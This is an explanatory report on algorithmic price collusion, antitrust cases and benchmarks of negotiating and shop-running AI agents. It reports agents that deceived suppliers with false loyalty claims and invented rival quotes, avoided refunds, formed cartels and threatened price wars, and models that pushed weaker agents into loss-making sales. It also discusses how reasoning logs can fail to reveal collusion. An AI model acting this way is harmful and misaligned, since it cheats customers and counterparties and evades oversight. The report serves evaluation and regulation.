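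When its rival charges $66, Seller 1's chance of a sale at any price *p* up to $66 is 0.942 − *p*/100. At $60, it sells to 34.2 percent of buyers and earns $17.11 per buyer. At $52, it would sell to 42.2 percent and earn $17.73. Its regret is the difference, $0.62 per buyer. At the competitive prices, its regret would be almost zero.

It isn't enough to compare the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Suppose Seller 1 can recognise the quarter of buyers who value both products below $50. It charges them $30 and everyone else $66, the same as Seller 2. It then earns $17.80 per buyer, slightly more than any single price would bring, so it appears to have no regret. Yet if it had charged $60 every time it charged $66, it would have earned $19.11. The audit therefore uses *calibrated regret*, which lets each price have its own replacement:

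regret = max over σ of (1/*T*) × Σ [(σ(*p*) − *c*) × *x*(σ(*p*)) − (*p* − *c*) × *x*(*p*)].

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *c* is the seller's cost, *x*(*p*) is the quantity it would sell at price *p* in a given round, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another.

If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks towards zero, their behaviour approaches an equilibrium of the one-round game, where threats have no force because there is no later round in which to carry them out. A pass applies only to the period in the data, so the same software could fail a year later. Failing doesn't prove collusion, because a seller that prices badly will fail too. Hartline and colleagues accept this, but argue that the law can fairly require every seller to meet the standard because good algorithms with low regret exist.

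Such a rule faces an old legal objection. In a 1988 case, Judge Breyer asked how anyone could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". The audit would more or less impose that order. It holds rivals' prices fixed when it calculates what the seller could have earned, so a seller that keeps its price up because it expects rivals to match any cut will fail the audit. The reply is that software, unlike a sales manager, can follow such an order. Algorithms with vanishing calibrated regret do not take into account how rivals might react, and they work whatever the rivals do.

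The data requirements are a bigger obstacle. Nobody observes how many units would have sold at $52 on a day when the price was $60. The seller's algorithm must therefore choose some prices at random and record the probability of each. If it charges a price one time in twenty, each sale at that price counts as twenty when the auditor estimates demand. Such estimates are noisy, and the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable verdict is

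*T* = ln(2*k*²/α) × 2 × (*k* × *P* / *r*)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where *k* is the number of possible prices, *P* the highest of them, *r* the regret the auditor tolerates, π the smallest probability of any price and α the accepted chance of error. The test reliably passes sellers with regret below *r* and fails those above 2*r*, so catching the seller with a regret of $0.62 requires an *r* of about $0.30. With ten possible prices up to $100, each charged at least 0.1 percent of the time, and a 5 percent chance of error, the formula gives about 185 trillion rounds. It covers the worst case, and much less data may do in practice, but no shop could get the guarantee. More random pricing would reduce the number, at the cost of worse prices and more regret.

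*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) makes the audit easier to use by no longer requiring sellers to try every price. A shop that always charges $2.99 and never $3.00 can still be audited. For an unused price, the auditor assumes the same sales as at the next lower price the seller did use, which is the most the seller could have sold. A seller passes only if its regret is low even on that assumption.

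They also show how a collusive seller can pass. Charging $60 against a rival's $66 is the right choice for a seller whose cost is about $26, so an auditor who knows only that Seller 1's cost is between $10 and $30 can't rule out that it chose the right price. In their simulation, pairs of Q-learning programs, again with costs of $10 and $20, mostly settled at $60 and $65. After a million rounds, the first seller's estimated regret was about $1.20 at its true cost of $10, but only $0.30 if its cost were $30. With a regret limit of $0.60, it would fail if the auditor knew its cost and pass if the auditor thought $30 was possible.

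Hartline and colleagues conclude that an automatic (*per se*) rule isn't enough on its own. The authority also has to investigate what the seller's costs could reasonably be, as it would under the case-by-case approach known as the *rule of reason*. Invoices showing those costs may well affect the outcome more than the choice of statistical method.

### High prices without threats

The Sherman Act, the main US federal law against price-fixing, has come to require proof that competitors expressly agreed. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Courts may infer an agreement from parallel prices, but only with additional evidence that the firms didn't act independently. Economists define collusion differently, as a scheme of rewards and punishments that keeps prices up. One natural reform would combine the legal and economic definitions and forbid algorithms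 that threaten to punish price cuts.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that such a ban would not be enough. In its simplest market, every buyer goes to the cheaper of two sellers. The first seller uses a learning algorithm with guaranteed vanishing regret. The second draws its prices at random from a fixed list and ignores what the first seller does, so it can't threaten the first seller.

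A small invented example shows how this raises prices. Suppose the good costs nothing to supply and every buyer will pay up to $100. The second seller charges $100 on 40 percent of occasions, $60 on 25 percent and $40 on 35 percent. The first seller's algorithm learns what it can earn by undercutting each of these prices:

| First seller's price | Share of buyers it wins | Profit per buyer |
|---|---|---|
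| $99 | 40% | $39.60 |
| $59 | 65% | $38.35 |
| $39 | 100% | $39.00 |

The first seller settles on $99 and wins 40 percent of buyers. The second seller wins the other 60 percent at $60 or $40, earning $29 when averaged over all buyers in the market. Buyers pay $68.60 on average, in a market where ordinary competition would push the price towards zero.

Numerical results in the paper suggest that better-chosen probabilities can raise prices further, to at least 74 percent of the monopoly price. The exact probabilities matter little, because any strategy that earns the second seller at least as much as purely random pricing leads to high prices, and the first seller shares in the profit. For some fixed lists of prices, neither seller could gain by switching algorithms, so the high prices can last.

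In the example, the second seller could win every buyer at $98, but only until the first seller's algorithm learned to undercut it. The second seller does better in the long run by leaving some buyers to its rival. A regret audit would detect this restraint, because the second seller could have charged $98 each time it charged $40, but the first seller would pass the audit.

*The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (Quanta Magazine, October 2025) reports that researchers disagree about what regulators should do with this result. Jason Hartline favours banning every pricing algorithm without low calibrated regret, though he doesn't count the example as collusion, which he calls "a two-way thing". Aaron Roth, who worked on the proof, replies that "one way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb", and that this has not historically been illegal. Hartline's rule would bring prices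 down if every seller followed it, but it would also make a shopkeeper liable for choosing prices at random. Hartline concedes that it wouldn't prevent every bad outcome when algorithms compete with people.

The result is a problem for any legal test based on agreement, because the sellers exchange no messages and make no threats, and the second one needn't even know what software its rival uses. Sethi (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that existing antitrust law can reach algorithmic tacit collusion, because the reasons for tolerating it among people don't apply to software. That argument is more persuasive for algorithms that track and match each other's prices than for a seller that ignores its rival.

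### Reading the agent's reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning before they choose a price, which provides evidence that older pricing programs don't. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested whether accurate reasoning goes with competitive pricing. They ran nine models in the standard two-seller market, each against a copy of itself, for 300 rounds at a time.

A separate language model read each agent's reasoning and listed the causes and effects it mentioned, such as the rival's price affecting the agent's own sales. Statistical tests on the prices, sales and profits showed which of these variables helped predict which others. The *faithfulness* score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the two sets of links agree. Lee and Park repeated the experiment with three sellers and eight of the models. For this version, they used a simpler measure that compared the sellers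 each agent discussed with the sellers whose prices it followed.

The table shows the profit-gain index and the faithfulness score for six of the models.

| Model | Index, two sellers | Index, three sellers | Faithfulness, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
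| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

Across the nine models, there was no significant relationship between faithfulness, meaning how accurately a model explained what drove its prices, and collusion. GPT-5 had the highest faithfulness score and still kept its prices above the competitive level. Sonnet 4.5 colluded most and had one of the lower scores. In one three-seller run, the Sonnet agents discussed every rival, but the tests found only one case in which one seller's prices followed another's.

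Lee and Park also checked whether the agents' stated aims matched their prices. The Claude models did best, because they wrote that they would cooperate and then did so. Someone could have detected the collusion by reading Sonnet's reasoning, even though the model misdescribed which variables mattered.

Lee and Park's experiment does not establish the claim in their paper's subtitle that monitoring an agent's reasoning "cannot detect collusion". They measured whether the reasoning was accurate, but did not test whether a person or program could identify the colluding agents from the logs. Their more modest conclusion, that nobody should rely on reasoning logs alone, is well supported. Investigators should search the logs for talk of cooperation or price wars, but should not treat an accurate explanation as a sign of innocence.

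The numbers are rough. Under one of the two prompts in the three-seller market, Sonnet's index averaged 0.41 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.69. The measure of intent also counted a price as cooperative only if it was higher than the rival's previous price, so two sellers who both kept charging the monopoly price would count as neutral.

Lee and Park suggest asking an agent what it would do after hypothetical moves by a competitor. This is similar to the laboratory test of forcing a price cut, and an authority could ask these questions if the firm handed over the model with its prompt and memory. An agent that recognised the test might change its answers, so the authority should compare those answers with the firm's real price history.

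### What the legal cases rest on

*RealPage* is the largest American case about pricing software so far. From late 2022, renters sued the company and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, alleging that its software let landlords collude to raise rents. The Justice Department brought its own case in 2024, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents. Because the alleged coordination ran through a common supplier, contracts and data flows can serve as evidence, much as they would if the landlords had coordinated directly. The claims therefore don't depend on proving tacit collusion.

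A federal court has approved settlements of nearly $360 million with the renters, according to a 15 October 2026 filing described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The landlord LivCor, a Blackstone subsidiary, also agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). Two other landlords settled with the District of Columbia for $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage that would stop its software from using competitors' recent non-public data to set rents.

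None of this establishes that the software raised rents. The official notice to renters, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the settling companies deny wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who is right. Evaluators will learn more about how pricing software affects margins from the German petrol stations, where nobody has proved any offence, than from the size of these payments.

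In its case against Amazon, the Federal Trade Commission makes a claim that involves no shared supplier and no alleged agreement with competitors. According to the commission's 2023 complaint, a system called Project Nessie predicted where other online shops would follow a price increase, raised Amazon's prices there, and kept them up once the others had followed. The complaint alleges that this earned Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit. Amazon has replied that the system was meant to stop price-matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that it scrapped the project years ago.

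The complaint alleges that Amazon switched the system off at times and later switched it on again. If so, Amazon's own records should allow a good test, because an economist could make several before-and-after comparisons for the same products. The important questions are whether rivals' prices rose only while the system was on, and whether Amazon would have lost money by raising its prices if rivals had not raised theirs too.

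No court has ruled on the claim. In October 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether to keep a trial date in late March, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that both have now filed their final pretrial answers, and that a judge will hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027. In August, the FTC and 22 states filed a separate suit over what Amazon charges advertisers (FTC, 2026).

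Some legislators have restricted pricing software without waiting for the courts. San Francisco banned automated rent-setting in 2024. Hartline and colleagues object that the ban also removes software that would make the rental market more competitive. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 restricts landlords' use of rent recommendations from software that collects and analyses several owners' data. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, applies to every industry. It forbids firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing others into adopting its prices. It also lets plaintiffs proceed without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action, which makes it easier for them to reach the stage where they can demand a firm's logs.

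The New York and California laws both concern software that uses competitors' data and serves more than one competitor. They fit the allegations against RealPage well, but neither clearly covers two sellers that each run their own algorithm and learn from public prices. The agents in most of the laboratory experiments came to overcharge in this way.

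## Testing agents that negotiate

When two agents negotiate, both shape the terms, whereas a shop's customer can only accept or refuse the posted price. The same deal can create value and shift it from one side to the other, so a test needs two scores. The *joint surplus* is the buyer's and seller's surplus added together, and the *division* is how much of it each side gets. Many negotiation tests merge the two or report only one.

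The good from the earlier examples is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 60 to supply. If only the price is open, every deal at a price between 60 and 100 creates a joint surplus of 40, and haggling only decides how the two sides split it. Suppose they also negotiate two other issues. Fast delivery is worth 12 to the buyer and costs the seller 4. A right to return the good is worth 3 to the buyer and costs the seller 10. The buyer asks for both, and the seller offers neither.

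| Terms | Worth to buyer | Cost to seller | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Both | 115 | 74 | 41 |
| Halfway on each | 107.5 | 67 | 40.5 |
| Fast delivery, no returns | 112 | 64 | 48 |

Meeting halfway on each issue creates almost no value. The agents do much better if the seller concedes on delivery and the buyer concedes on returns, a trade that negotiation researchers call *logrolling*. At a price of 88, each side then gains 24. Raising the price to 95 moves 7 from the buyer to the seller and leaves the total at 48. All the deals that create 48 lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of deals in which neither side can gain unless the other loses.

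To find the deal in the last row of the table, each agent has to learn what the other cares about. But a buyer that reveals how much it values fast delivery also tells the seller how much to charge for it.

### Why some good deals fail

Private information can also prevent a worthwhile trade. Suppose a seller with a cost of 60 knows only that the buyer values the good at either 65 or 100, with equal probability. Asking for 65 guarantees a profit of 5, while asking for 100 earns 40 half the time, or 20 on average. So the seller asks for 100, and half the time loses a buyer who would have paid 65.

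In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under certain conditions, no trading rules will lead self-interested traders to complete every worthwhile trade and no others. The conditions are that each side knows only its own value or cost, neither can be sure that a worthwhile trade exists, both are free to walk away, and nobody subsidises the deal.

In the standard example, the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Under the best possible rules, they trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. Seven of every 16 worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the traders still capture 27/32, or about 84 percent, of the first-best gains. A pair of agents that captures 84 percent in such a market has done as well as self-interested traders can.

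Agents can still be at fault when a deal fails. The theorem doesn't apply when both sides know for certain that a worthwhile trade exists, and agents that honestly reveal their limits can do better than the maximum it allows, though they risk being exploited. An evaluator should compare results with the first best and, where possible, with the most that self-interested traders could achieve given what they know.

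### Easy agreement, poor terms

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 negotiations over shopping, meal deliveries, taxi rides and flats. They range from one buyer facing one seller to markets with several of each. The agents exchange messages and full contracts for up to 20 rounds. Each has access only to its own valuations of terms such as delivery speed or lease length. Five models took part, each as both buyer and seller.

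The models usually reached agreement, with only 0.6 to 8.2 percent of negotiations running out of time, depending on the model. But the average deal captured only 57 to 67 percent of the maximum joint surplus. Liu and colleagues counted a deal as fair and efficient if it was close to the Pareto frontier and the product of the two sides' shares of that maximum was at least 0.20. On the frontier, this requires the worse-off side to get at least about 28 percent. No model met this standard in more than 8.9 percent of its agreements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the frontier more often than GPT-5.4 (21.2 percent of deals against 14.5), but the two had almost the same rate of fair and efficient deals because many of Claude's were lopsided.

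The maximum assumes full knowledge of both sides' preferences, which the agents didn't have. Some of the missing 33 to 43 percent may therefore be unavoidable, and the benchmark doesn't estimate how much.

AgenticPay's headline figure, GlobalScore, merges joint surplus and division. For a deal in the first round it is

20 + 80 × 4 × *b* × *s*,

where *b* and *s* are the buyer's and seller's shares of the maximum joint surplus. Each further round takes off 1 percent. Suppose one deal wastes nothing but gives 90 percent to the buyer and 10 percent to the seller, while another wastes 40 percent and gives each side 30. Both score 48.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, 42.3, which by itself can't tell a reader whether its deals were wasteful or one-sided.

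### When a better score is only a bigger share

TERMS-Bench has the opposite problem, because it mainly measures how much the tested agent takes. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran each of 13 models through 1,800 negotiations over a single price. The opponent was a program with a known limit, urgency and bargaining style, and a language model only put its decisions into words. In a third of the negotiations, no price could suit both sides.

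Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95 percent of the worthwhile deals. The table shows five models and a simple script that gives up 30 percent of its remaining room in each offer. The two middle columns are percentages of the available surplus, with failed deals counted as zero.

| Agent | Worthwhile deals closed | Agent's share | Left for opponent | Negotiations with serious rule violations |
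|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 29.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 26.5% | 1.33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.1% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 30 percent script | 99.9% | 38.7% | 61.2% | 0% |

When price is the only term being negotiated, every worthwhile deal creates all the available surplus, so the share of deals closed also measures the joint surplus. A firm that replaces Doubao with Claude Opus 4.6 gains 17.2 points, its opponents lose 17.8, and the total falls slightly. By this report's definition, that extra profit is extractive, even if Claude only bargained hard. A firm that replaces GPT-4o-mini with Doubao gains 33.3 points, and its opponents also gain 14.4 because many more deals close. Both changes would raise the firm's score on a leaderboard based on the agent's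 share.

A high deal rate also doesn't show whether an agent made mistakes. GLM-5.1 earned more per completed deal than any other model, but it committed a serious violation, such as going beyond its own price limit, in 1.33 percent of its negotiations. Qwen3.6-Plus committed one in 2.06 percent of its negotiations and was the only model to agree to a deal when none was worthwhile.

The opponent's wording also affected how much the agents earned. Some versions of its script gave genuine hints about its bargaining style, which should have helped the agents, but all 13 models earned less with the hints than without them, by up to 6.3 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents conceding too much to friendly messages and reacting badly to pressure.

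### Deals that should never happen

The opponent program in TERMS-Bench never accepts a price beyond its limit, so the test can't detect an agent that talks others into losing money. A test can detect this only if the opponent is able to make mistakes.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025, with each model as buyer paired with each model as seller. Each pair bargained over 600 products. For 200 of these, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so any deal would destroy value.

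As a buyer, OpenAI's o3 got weaker models to sell at a loss, although their instructions forbade it. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5 percent of the no-deal cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent. Averaged over all sellers, the rate was 5 percent with o3 as the buyer and at most 0.4 percent with any other model. When o3 bargained with a copy of itself, the seller never made this mistake.

A test limited to worthwhile trades would not have revealed this, and o3 would have scored very well. As a seller, it first asked for about three times its cost, then conceded quickly. It closed 95.6 percent of worthwhile deals and kept 77 percent of the surplus from them.

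Agents can also lose money without any pressure. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts in 9,840 negotiations. In the main self-play runs, the weakest models agreed to a loss-making contract in 19.2 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle tier and none for the strongest. Usually the buyer had overestimated its revenue. When a weak agent loses money, evaluators therefore have to check whether it would have lost as much against a harmless opponent.

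### Quantity, payment and patience

The contracts in Liang and Xu's study have two terms, a quantity and a total payment. The product costs the seller 30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for 60. Demand averages either 80 units or 40, and only the buyer knows which. The quantity determines the joint surplus, and the payment determines how the buyer and seller split it.

At these prices, joint surplus is highest when the quantity equals average demand, reaching about 2,160 when demand is high and 960 when it is low. Sellers that made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, roughly halfway between the best quantities for high and low demand. A contract for 60 units would waste about 17 percent of the surplus with a high-demand buyer and 38 percent with a low-demand one, whatever the payment.

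Liang and Xu compared the agents with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other's offers. In the model, every round of delay shrinks the surplus. The equilibrium captures the maximum possible surplus when the buyer opens, but only 92.9 percent of it when the uninformed seller opens, because a low-demand buyer turns down the first offer and makes a counteroffer in the next round.

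| | Language models | Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of first best, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of first best, counting delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The cost of delay in the last row comes from discount factors that the researchers assigned. Under these, one more round could cost a side 10 to 60 percent of its profit, even though a round between language models takes seconds. Liang and Xu treat the row's figure as a stress test, and the 95.4 percent is more informative for most purposes. Of the missing 4.6 points, 2.9 came from poor contract terms, 1.1 from failed deals and 0.6 from loss-making ones.

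Their summary is that capability creates value and patience divides it. The model's tier accounted for 66 percent of the variation in efficiency that their experimental factors explained, and the two sides' patience accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how the value was divided. But those factors together explained only 7 percent of all the variation in efficiency and 15 percent in the division, so the summary is too strong. The firm also sets its agent's patience in the prompt and can tell it to bargain as if delay cost less than it does. An evaluator should therefore test several patience settings and report them alongside the model's name.

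The study also shows why testing an agent only against itself can mislead. When two copies of Qwen3-Max negotiated, the buyer took 91 percent of the surplus, which could reflect strong buying or weak selling. Against GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max got about 60 percent as a buyer and only 27 percent as a seller, so weak selling explains most of the original result.

### Warmth and toughness

The largest test so far of whether a bargaining agent should be friendly or tough is a competition organised mainly by researchers at MIT. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) recruited 278 people to write instructions for agents. The agents then completed 180,098 negotiations over used furniture, a rental contract and a job. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance.

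Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. In the deals they completed, they earned fewer points than cold agents and did not create significantly more joint surplus, so there was no sign that warmth helped agents find better terms. Dominant agents took more from each completed deal but failed to reach a deal more often.

Agents can also use friendliness to extract value. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), one successful agent, Therapist 2.0, was instructed to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get "every drop of value". The agent that took the most for itself tricked opponents into revealing confidential information, and those opponents rated it among the worst to deal with.

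These results are correlations, because the participants chose their own instructions, and those who asked for warmth may have written better prompts in other ways. Other evidence is mixed. Aggressive instructions made no clear difference in Anthropic's market, and o3 combined tough opening offers with a high deal rate. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. Settling the question would require an experiment that adds a friendly or a tough sentence to otherwise identical prompts.

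### Project Deal

Unlike these simulations, Anthropic's classified-ads market, Project Deal, involved real goods and real owners. Before it opened, Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a workplace chat program, without asking the employees to approve anything.

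In two of the four parallel runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants rated the results of all four runs before learning which one was real. The real one was an all-Opus run in which the agents made 186 deals totaling just over $4,000, and the participants then met to exchange the goods.

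| Finding | Size | Created value or transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals in the real run | 186, for just over $4,000 | Probably created value, but nobody measured how much |
| Opus instead of Haiku as seller | $2.68 more for the same item | Transfer from buyer |
| Opus instead of Haiku as buyer | $2.45 less for the same item | Transfer from seller |
| Deals per person with Opus instead of Haiku | 2.07 more | Unclear |

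The $4,000 is total sales, which is a poor measure of surplus. Most of the deals probably left both sides better off, since the agents knew roughly what their principals would accept. Anthropic could have roughly estimated the surplus from the asking prices and spending limits recorded in the interviews, but it reports no estimate. It also didn't run a version in which the employees traded for themselves, so the experiment can't show how much value the agents added.

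The price effects are transfers, and they are large relative to the median price of $12. But if both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the two effects nearly cancel, and the estimated price rises by only 23 cents. Each person has a reason to pay for a better agent, but if everyone does, nobody gains much on price. Unless the better agents also find better matches, the money spent on upgrades is wasted, like the sellers' spending in Tullock's contest.

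The extra deals might reflect better matching, or Opus agents might have taken them from people represented by Haiku. The four runs produced 782 completed trades in total, so the three runs other than the real one averaged 199, even though two of them included Haiku agents. These totals don't suggest that weaker agents reduced the amount of trade, but weaker agents may have changed who did the trading.

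Anthropic also reports that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because in a sample this small only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been statistically significant.

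The ratings of individual deals are also hard to interpret. Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where 1 meant unfair to one side and 7 meant unfair to the other. The average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Two very unfair deals, rated 1 and 7, would also average 4, so the ratings' typical distance from 4 would be more useful. Still, the conclusion is plausible. In the real run, each person made about five purchases and sales in total. If a weaker agent lost about $2.50 on each, it would have cost its user perhaps $14, which is easy to miss across assorted second-hand goods.

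The participants were colleagues who volunteered and would meet in person to hand over the goods, so the results are weak evidence about bargaining between strangers or firms. A stronger model also may not have the same advantage everywhere. In Liang and Xu's study, the better of two OpenAI models took more from the other as both buyer and seller, but Qwen3-Max, a top model, did poorly as a seller against comparable models from other companies.

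### Running the test

The negotiations should include at least two issues besides price, since bargaining over one price can't show whether an agent finds good trades. About a third should have no worthwhile deal. Every agent should play both buyer and seller, on the same cases, against four kinds of opponent:

| Opponent | What it helps to show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | What happens if everyone uses it | Whether a high buyer share means strong buying or weak selling |
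| A weaker agent | Whether the agent profits from others' mistakes | Losses that the weaker agent would have made anyway |
| A stronger agent | Whether the agent protects its principal | Harm that the agent does to weaker opponents |
| A scripted bargainer | Differences between agents under identical conditions | Deception and pressure, if the script ignores messages |

To address the second row's problem, the evaluator can also pair the weaker agent with a harmless script and count only the losses beyond that baseline. A script that tries to cheat is also useful. Liu and colleagues ran a small test with a buyer that offered the full asking price but slipped in an extreme clause, such as a right to a refund for a hundred years. Sellers run by GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B consistently refused.

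For each pairing, the evaluator should report joint surplus as a share of the maximum possible, counting failed deals as zero and harmful ones as negative. A separate column should show how the two agents split the surplus, and how a reference agent and the same opponents split it. If the tested agent earns 15 more than the reference agent but joint surplus is only 5 higher, the other 10 came from the opponent.

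In a simulation, the evaluator can easily find false statements by checking each message against the true values, costs and rival offers. Deciding which ones matter is harder. One agent in Project Deal, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, invented a story about moving into a new home, and the lie apparently harmed nobody. But an invented competitor quote, like those the vending-machine agents gave their suppliers, can change the price. The evaluator should record bluffs about an agent's own limit separately from false claims about the product or other offers. To find out whether a false statement affected the deal, the evaluator can restart the negotiation just before it, replace it with the truth, and repeat this several times.

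A *regretted deal* leaves a principal worse off than walking away, judged by the principal's true values. Some regretted deals only move surplus to the other side, while those in the no-deal cases also destroy it, so evaluators should count the two kinds separately. When the principals are real people, the evaluator should ask them again once they have the goods, which can reveal mistakes such as buying a duplicate snowboard. A small test can miss regretted deals if they are rare. If an agent causes none in 200 no-deal cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, or 15,000 harmful deals in a million such negotiations.

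## Testing agents that run a business

An agent that runs a business has to bargain with suppliers, set prices, answer complaints and deal with competitors, often for months. It can earn money honestly or dishonestly in each of these jobs. The best-known test of such agents is the one mentioned earlier, in which agents running vending machines formed cartels.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500, one vending machine in San Francisco and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, emails them to haggle and place orders, and moves the deliveries from a storeroom to the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, and an agent that misses more than ten daily payments in a row goes out of business.

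The designers deliberately made the business hard to run. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or advertise one deal and then try to switch to a worse one. Deliveries run late, good suppliers close down, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

In Vending-Bench Arena, the multi-agent version, rivals can also email and trade with each other. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a match in which the agents knew that their rivals were AI models but not which ones, because every model used a human name. The agents could also complain to a "management" address, which always replied that it might or might not act on the report and never acted on any.

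### Four ways to earn $1,000

An agent's score is its bank balance at the end of the year. Leaving out smaller items, this is

final balance = 500 + sales − payments to suppliers − refunds − site fees.

A dollar counts the same toward the balance wherever it comes from. The table shows four invented ways to raise the balance by $1,000 in a market where a bottle costs $1.50 to supply.

| What the agent does | Effect on everyone else | Total surplus |
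|---|---|---|
| Sells 1,000 more bottles at $2.50 to people who value them at $3 | +$500 | +$1,500 |
| Invents a rival quote and saves 10 cents on each of 10,000 bottles | −$1,000 | 0 |
| Refuses to refund $1,000 for faulty goods | −$1,000 | 0 |
| Joins two rivals in a cartel that earns each seller $1,000 and costs customers $3,600 | −$1,600 | −$600 |

All four agents would get the same score. The designer of a simulation could also fill in the other two columns, because they choose the demand formula and can set each supplier's cost.

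The balance also leaves out the cost of running the agent. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fees for a simulated year of $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Astra's average balance was $15,515 and Sol's was $14,428, so subtracting the fees cuts Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381. This comparison is rough because the fees are real and the earnings are simulated, but a firm would have to pay those fees out of its earnings.

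Without surplus figures, a reader at least needs a record of what the agent did to reach its balance. The company publishes examples from each model's emails, notes and reasoning, and these have been more informative than the leaderboard.

### The 2026 results

Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February with an average balance of $8,018, compared with $5,478 for the previous leader, Gemini 3. Besides forming a cartel, it avoided paying refunds and got a price cut of about 40 percent from a supplier by falsely claiming to be a loyal customer, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Its successor, Opus 4.7, and the more powerful Mythos Preview behaved similarly.

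Opus 4.8 was more honest but worse at running the shop. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception by the model in May, although it still fixed prices, less often than earlier models. After one agreement, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they abandoned the agreed price. It made these threats in emails, so evaluators could find them without forcing a price cut.

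Claude Fable 5 went back to deceiving suppliers in June. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer to control that competitor's prices. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 proposed every cartel in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, but GPT-5.5 never did.

Five runs are few, so the company also compared the two models in other business simulations. Opus 4.8 formed cartels in 4 of 12 runs, compared with the 9 of 12 mentioned above for Fable 5. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was also more than double that of Opus 4.8. A cartel affects customers the same way whether it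 came from a more collusive agent or a more talkative one, so an evaluator should report both the number of cartels and the rate of coordination attempts per email.

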